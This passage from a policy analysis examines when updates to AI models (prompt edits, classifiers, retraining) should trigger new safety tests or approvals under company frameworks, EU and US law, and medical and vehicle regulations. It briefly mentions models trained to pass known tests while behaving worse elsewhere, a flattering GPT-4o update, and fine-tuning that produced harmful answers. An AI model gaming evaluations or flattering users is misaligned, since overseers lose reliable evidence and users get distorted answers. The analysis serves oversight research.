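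The word "unexpectedly" is awkward because a developer can discover an unexpected increase only by testing for it. Automated tests can help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, states only that OpenAI "may" conduct "lighter-touch" tests at points such as the release of an updated model.

These rules may soon change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

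Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals better with unexpected increases in capability. The company checks various versions of a model for capability changes after a round of further training. The framework requires a full assessment if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes this could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. A release to a few trusted testers may be exempt.

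Google DeepMind sensibly compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment. If a company retests after a five-point gain and each update adds one point, this method triggers new tests at the fifth update, whereas comparing each version only with the previous one never would. However, the company itself decides what is "material". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

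### Triggers in the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models send the European Commission a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". As OpenAI explains, the causes could include further training, riskier uses or a serious incident. Under the Code, another possible cause is a material change in a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave. If a deliberate change requires a new report, the developer must finish the risk assessment before releasing the change.

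Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with three exceptions. They can skip the update if the model hasn't materially changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model they have already assessed. To use the last exception, the developer must show, roughly, that the model scores no higher on quick tests of dangerous capabilities and has no other known difference that would increase the risk. The developer also doesn't need independent outside evaluators for such a model. This exception saves a lot of work on minor versions, but quick tests may miss changes in behavior they weren't designed to find.

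California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. They can publish the report at the same time as the release, so the law doesn't impose a waiting period on an urgent patch. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, which lets each company set its own threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has been amended to be close to California's law and uses essentially the same test.

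The table applies these triggers to three kinds of update, assuming that the rule covers the developer.

| Rule | System-prompt edit | Classifier change | New snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No new analysis | Later report if noteworthy | Separate analysis only if "significantly more capable" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Usually nothing | Review if there is evidence that safeguards aren't working | Tests for every frontier model, but for minor updates only after an unexpected jump in capability |
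| Google DeepMind's framework | Usually nothing | No new capability assessment | Quick check after further training, full assessment if both conditions apply |
| EU Code | New report only if it materially undermines the safety justification | New report if the justification depended on the old classifier | New report after a material change |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably nothing | Unclear, but probably nothing for a small change | Report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one |

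None of these rules would reliably require new tests for the companion's patch, even if its provider were large enough for them to apply. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, for example, includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The company frameworks mostly cover dangerous new abilities, whereas a regression usually makes a model behave worse with the abilities it already has. The June snapshot is no better than the March one at designing weapons or attacking computers. The instruction that made Grok match the tone of hateful posts also changed its behavior rather than its abilities, and would probably have triggered nothing in the table.

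The rules cover classifiers somewhat better. If a developer justified releasing a model by citing a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens, loosening that classifier would weaken the justification. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. But none of these rules would be triggered if a classifier became too strict and cut off people in a crisis.

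### Disputes over missed requirements

Outsiders rarely have enough information to show that a company skipped a required test. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own. The group believed OpenAI's own framework required these safeguards because OpenAI was treating the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied violating the law and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

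The OpenAI framework's wording partly supports both sides. Its description of the risk refers to cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but its list of required safeguards doesn't repeat that condition. Ambiguity like this can apparently leave a company to interpret a trigger it wrote itself.

Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The weaker tests seem more worrying than the delay because they could have made a model look less capable than it was.

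### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence.

A *capability trigger* would require a full re-evaluation if an update changed benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly changed refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or gave the model a new dangerous ability. A *drift trigger* would require the provider to update its documentation if replies to a large set of prompts differed too much from earlier replies, even if nobody could tell whether the new ones were better or worse. A *component trigger* would require the provider to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to parts such as the system prompt, classifiers, routing or tools.

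The proposal would cover far more than current practice does. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied document substantial re-evaluation for major releases, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Editing the companion's system prompt or adding the delusion classifier would always lead to disclosure. The June snapshot would probably activate the drift trigger and need a full re-evaluation if its refusals had changed significantly.

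Setting the thresholds would be difficult. Abraham and Bucknall call theirs illustrative and leave open which behaviors should count. If the threshold were a two-point change in the average refusal rate, an update that wrongly refused 3% more medical questions and wrongly answered 3% more questions about poisons could leave the average unchanged and so not reach the threshold. Ordinary randomness would trigger a much lower threshold. Separate thresholds for the most dangerous subjects would help, though each would need enough test cases to be reliable.

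Providers could also train their models to do well on the known tests while behavior elsewhere got worse. This is *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that neither would eliminate the problem. Changing every test would make it impossible to compare versions, so a regulator would probably need to keep some tests fixed and replace the rest.

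Outside testers would also need permission, since many providers' terms restrict benchmarking. The proposal therefore includes legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. The proposal is designed for hosted models and doesn't yet cover weights that anyone can download and modify.

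Component triggers are the hardest to evade by training because they depend on whether the provider changed something, not on how the model scores. They are also the least informative, since a provider that edits its system prompt several times a week would produce a long list of mostly harmless changes. The list alone would not show which edit made the companion doubt a woman who was telling the truth, but it would give her lawyer, a regulator or the integrator a date to start looking from.

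## Keeping approvals and safety cases valid through updates

Re-evaluation shows how the June snapshot behaves, but not whether an approval of the March version still applies or whether the provider can keep relying on its safety argument for that version.

An authority can grant an approval, as when a European regulator approves a type of car for sale. Many EU product laws instead require a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that a product meets the law's requirements. The manufacturer often does this check itself. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company may write one for a regulator or for its own managers.

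### What an approval covers

Each of these covers a particular configuration. The companion's configuration would include the March snapshot, the system prompt, the filters, the memory and serving settings, and the people the provider expects to use it. The same weights with a different prompt, or with teenagers as users, would be a different configuration.

A system's intended purpose can change even if its software doesn't. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the AI Act derives that purpose partly from sales and promotional materials. If the integrator began advertising its wellbeing service to employers as a way to decide whom to promote, the old assessment would no longer fit.

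A safety case consists of claims, evidence and assumptions, and a single update can undermine all three. Suppose the provider lets the companion remember a year of conversations instead of a day. Its safety case claims that the companion starts each day with no memory of the previous day's delusion, which is now false. The case cites tests on conversations of up to 50 messages. Those results are still accurate, but they no longer represent normal use. The case also assumes that few people talk to the companion for more than an hour a day, which may stop being true because a companion that remembers people is more attractive. The provider can find the false claim by rereading the case, but it needs new tests to replace the evidence and usage data to check the assumption.

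*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) interprets the AI Act as a way of deciding whether a changed system is still the one the provider assessed. A change within the assessed limits leaves the approval intact, but it can still mislead people who know the system well. For example, if an update makes an AI companion quicker to suggest a doctor, a counselor who has learned over months when to trust it may misread the suggestion as a sign of serious illness.

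### What survives a new classifier or retraining

The table lists some claims that the companion's safety case might contain. It compares adding the delusion classifier to the March snapshot with retraining the weights.

| Claim | After adding the classifier | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | Survives, because the weights are the same | Needs new tests |
| Stalking victims get a serious answer | Needs new tests, because the classifier may interrupt them | Needs new tests |
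| The classifier stops most replies that endorse delusions | Needs its own evidence | Needs new tests, because the model may word these replies differently |
| One user can't log in to another's account | Survives | Survives |
| Staff can restore the previous version within an hour | Survives after a short drill | Survives after a short drill, if the March snapshot is still available |

The claim about accounts remains valid after both updates because ordinary login code enforces it. An update could invalidate a claim that the model never reveals another user's conversations if that claim depends on how the model responds to an attacker's text.

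Retraining a model can also undermine the evidence that an unchanged classifier works. In the earlier example, the March snapshot endorsed the delusion in 300 of the 1,000 daily conversations that involved one. If the classifier stops 95% of those replies, 15 reach users. The June snapshot endorses the delusion in only 50 conversations. But if those endorsements are subtler, and the classifier stops only 60% of them because it was trained on the March snapshot's replies, 20 reach users. The system then delivers slightly more endorsements than before, even though the model produces one-sixth as many.

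### Four legal tests for a substantial modification

Under EU law, some updates are large enough to need a new assessment. The general test for this is in the *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's manual on product rules. White & Case's *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce* explains that the June 2022 revision filled gaps on software and modified products. Three laws have their own versions of the test.

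| Source | When an update is a substantial modification |
|---|---|
| Blue Guide | It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment didn't foresee; it changes the hazard or raises the risk; and the company supplies the changed product |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 3(30) | It affects compliance with the Act's security requirements for products, or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product |
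| AI Act, Article 3(23) | The provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose |
| Product Liability Directive | The relevant product safety law treats it as substantial. If that law sets no threshold, the update must make an unforeseen change to performance, purpose or type, and also change the hazard, create a new one or raise the risk |

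Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes to it don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

Foresight therefore matters a great deal. In one example from the European Commission's March 2026 draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a messaging app can add group chats without being substantially modified, because the manufacturer had already assessed the risks of group chats. By the same standard, the companion's provider would have to describe the planned retraining, its likely side effects and the safeguards against them. Writing that it "may retrain the model to improve safety" would not be enough to make every later update count as planned.

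### Security fixes and behavioral fixes

The Cyber Resilience Act generally exempts security fixes. Lewis Silkin quotes the final guidance, which applies the exemption "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes". The companion's provider could therefore retrain the model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages without creating a new product, as long as the retraining did not change the intended purpose or add security risks.

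The size of a fix matters less than its effect on risk and purpose. In one example from the Commission's draft, a manufacturer fixes a vulnerability in a program that encrypts files on the user's device by moving the encryption to its own servers. The draft treats this as a substantial modification because users now have to send their files to those servers. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance lists materially altered data flows as an example of a change that may be substantial. If the companion's provider tried to stop prompt injection by sending every conversation to another company for screening, that fix might not be exempt. The draft also treats adding a small "remember me" feature as a substantial modification because the feature stores login tokens that a thief could use, a risk the manufacturer in the example had not assessed.

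Under the Cyber Resilience Act, training the companion to stop endorsing delusions may not need an exemption, even though it isn't a security fix. If the training affects neither security nor the intended purpose, it isn't a substantial modification, even if it changes every reply.

The Product Liability Directive could lead to a different result. The June snapshot responds differently from the March one, and its skeptical responses to stalking victims are arguably a new hazard. If the provider foresaw neither in its original risk assessment, the behavioral fix could make the June version a new product, with the consequences for liability described earlier. It is also unclear which part of the directive's test applies. A court might treat the Cyber Resilience Act as the relevant safety law and find that the update is therefore not substantial. But a cybersecurity law probably sets no threshold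 for harmful advice, so the directive's own test should apply.

The AI Act has no special exemption for security fixes. Suppose the integrator adapts the companion to rank emergency patients by urgency, which is a high-risk use. If training against prompt injection made the system worse at recognizing heart attacks, the update could be exempt under the Cyber Resilience Act but still require a new conformity assessment under the AI Act.

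The Blue Guide lets a company reuse old tests in a new assessment for aspects of the product that the modification didn't affect, but the company has to demonstrate which aspects those are. This is fairly easy if the modification only changed a classifier outside the model, but much harder if it retrained the model's weights, because retraining may affect any reply.

The transitional rules also discourage thorough repairs. According to Mayer Brown, high-risk systems already in service when the AI Act's postponed duties begin will have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. A company might therefore keep adding small filters to an old system rather than replace a flawed model. The exemption may not cover public authorities.

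DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology industry association, complains that EU product laws define "substantial modification" inconsistently. The European Parliament has called for a harmonized definition and a standard assessment procedure. The planned European product act may be an opportunity to adopt them, since its three initiatives include a review of the general framework for product rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). With a common definition, companies would no longer have to apply four different tests, but they would still have to find out what retraining had changed.

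### The compute threshold for modified models

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if making it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Suppose the companion's model learned from 10 trillion tokens, and the integrator fine-tunes all its weights on 10,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. For a model of a given size, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fraction is:

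$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 2{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000002$$

That is 0.0002% of the original computation. The integrator would need more than 160,000 times as much text to reach a third.

The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies from documenting a model they barely trained. But it measures the computation used to modify a model, which can be a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changes. Betley and colleagues needed only about 6,000 programming examples to make GPT-4o give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Afdideh and colleagues cite an objection by Hacker and Holweg that the threshold may also miss activation steering, which can substantially alter behavior with negligible computation. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems partly fill this gap because they depend on purpose and compliance, regardless of computation, but they wouldn't help with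 a companion chatbot that isn't high-risk.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. To get this approval, the manufacturer includes a *predetermined change control plan* in its application. The plan describes each planned change, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks.

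The device's intended use, the test methods and the pass marks are fixed in advance. The manufacturer may then make the listed modifications without a new application, for example by retraining the software on images from another brand of scanner. If a modification fails its test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan needs a new FDA review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

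In February 2020 the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, AI software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan of this kind. The product suits the approach because its task is narrow and has a clear measure of success. Cardiologists can judge whether the images are good enough for a diagnosis, and the manufacturer can repeat that test after every update.

Most of the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list don't have such a plan. The plans that do exist may lack detail. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions, which found that companies persistently left out technical details reviewers need to evaluate a model's reliability and changes. A vague plan could allow changes that the FDA never properly considered.

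### UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software

UN Regulation No. 156 relies more on the manufacturer's procedures. Before approving a vehicle, an authority checks the manufacturer's *software update management system*, which includes its procedures for recording versions, confirming compatibility and deciding whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years. In the EU, new cars have had to comply since July 2024.

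The procedures and the vehicle's approved characteristics are set beforehand. The manufacturer may change other software, such as the music player, without consulting the authority again. If an update affects an approved function, such as steering, the authority must decide whether to extend the approval or require new tests. If an update fails partway, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

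Inspectors can read the relevant software version or identification number from the car itself and compare it with the approval. No AI provider in Abraham and Bucknall's study offers a comparable check.

Good procedures don't guarantee that the manufacturer understands what an update does. Waymo released an update in August 2025 and learned only afterwards that the update made cars pass stopped school buses. Under a system like Regulation 156, a change to approved driving software would go back to the authority, but the authority would discover this fault only if somebody thought to test the cars with a stopped school bus.

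### Safety cases that change with the system

Engineers can also revise a safety case continuously. They link each claim to its evidence, and each piece of evidence to the component versions tested. When an update replaces a component, a program marks all evidence that depends on the old version as out of date. Engineers also monitor measures of the system in use to check whether the claims remain true. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, calls these measures *safety performance indicators*.

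With this method, the company decides in advance which claims must hold, how to measure them and what results are acceptable. For the companion, it might test a sample of conversations involving delusions and require that no more than 2% of replies endorse the delusion. The company may then change any component, provided it replaces the evidence affected by the change. It must conduct a review if a result exceeds the limit, an assumption fails or evidence is missing.

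A continuously revised case would immediately show that retraining had invalidated the March results. It would also detect some problems that arise without an update, such as when users start having much longer conversations. But monitoring detects failures only after they have happened to someone, and only if reviewers or classifiers recognize them. If nobody measures how the companion treats stalking victims, the case could still appear valid while they get worse answers. A company could also raise its limit to 3% after a bad result, so someone outside the team that releases updates should have to approve changes to the limits.

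Ferrario and Hatherley would use similar thresholds to decide whom to inform. They would escalate the most serious changes, notify the people whose work is affected by smaller ones, and leave the rest in a log. They argue that announcing every change would overload users, but that announcing none would undermine users' reasons for relying on the system. The wellbeing service might therefore send its counselors a short note that the companion now recommends doctors more often, but it would not need to tell clients about a faster server.

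### Can a general-purpose model's changes be specified?

A change control plan is much harder to write for the companion than for Caption Guidance. People may ask the companion about grief, prayer, medication or a former partner, so no list of tasks could cover everything that retraining might change.

The provider could instead promise to release only updates that pass an agreed set of tests, but the tests may miss some regressions. Most of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warmer would have passed tests limited to broad knowledge, mathematics and refusals, despite their new errors.

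Some changes are easier to specify. The provider could set upper and lower limits for the classifier's sensitivity, test both limits and several points in between, and then adjust it within that range. It could also get approval for adding helpline numbers to a document that the companion looks up. Retraining plans are more plausible for a service with a narrow purpose. For example, an integrator that used the model only to sort messages into ten categories could test each category and set a limit on how far its accuracy may fall.

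The integrator would also depend on the provider's schedule. If the provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring a snapshot, the integrator has to finish assessing the replacement in that time, find another model or suspend its service. It could write the tests beforehand, but it couldn't describe the next snapshot until the provider had built it.

AI agents are harder still, because they can accumulate memories and adjust their behavior without anyone releasing an update. The AI Act permits changes that the provider anticipated, but as of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues had found no guidance from the EU's AI Office on changes in behavior during use. A provider could fix what an agent may remember and which tools it may use, but probably no one could specify in advance everything the agent might do with them.

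### Urgent patches and full approval

Critics of repeated approval point out that each week of paperwork leaves people exposed to a known flaw. If every patch has a fixed cost, companies will also save up patches and release them less often. Some may decide not to look for flaws they would then have to fix. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers who need an outside assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act to book it early because capacity is limited, but they can't book months ahead for an urgent patch. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject stopping updates altogether, because a system that never changes becomes less suited to a changing environment.

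People who want fuller tests reply that a hurried patch may move the danger to someone else. The companion's retraining protects people with delusions but puts people who are really being followed at more risk, and nobody consulted them. The provider benefits when the complaints stop, while a user who gets a worse answer may never know that an update caused it. OpenAI and Waymo both test extensively, yet OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and Waymo's school bus fault still reached the public.

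How much approval delays an update depends on who does the assessment. For most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, providers can do their own conformity assessment, and much of the delay then comes from tests that a careful provider would run anyway. The objection is stronger when the provider has to wait for an outside body or repeat tests on parts that a small patch couldn't have affected.

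The common compromise is to allow a provisional patch immediately and require full tests soon afterwards. Some existing laws have similar provisions. American manufacturers of internet-connected medical devices must have procedures for patching critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible, outside their regular update cycle. Article 46 of the AI Act lets an authority temporarily authorize a high-risk system for exceptional reasons, including the protection of life and health, while the conformity assessment continues. However, the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, so this would be a slow way to approve an emergency patch.

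A provisional patch makes most sense when it doesn't change the model's weights. Over six weeks of testing, the unprotected March snapshot would endorse delusions in about 12,600 conversations. A classifier that stops 95% of those replies would reduce the number to 630. Most of the benefit would then come before the June snapshot is ready, so the provider would have much less reason to rush the retraining. But at the earlier false positive rate, the classifier would also wrongly flag about 420,000 harmless conversations in those six weeks. If a more cautious model took over those conversations, it would need testing too.

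An emergency rule could therefore require the quick tests and limited release described earlier, along with a public record of the patch. It should also require the provider to compare each patch with the last fully tested version, as Google DeepMind does with its models. Providers should normally complete the full regression tests before releasing retrained weights, unless the known flaw is severe and no filter or restriction can contain it.

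Being able to reverse a patch helps, but it doesn't undo harm already done. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object it has broken. Similarly, restoring the March snapshot wouldn't help a woman who had already decided not to call the police.

A provisional approval also needs an expiry date. But if the companion's patch expired after 30 days and the service automatically returned to the unprotected March snapshot, users would be exposed to the original flaw again. When it releases the patch, the provider should name a safer fallback, such as the March snapshot with the classifier. If it has no acceptable fallback, it should have to suspend the affected function until the tests are finished.
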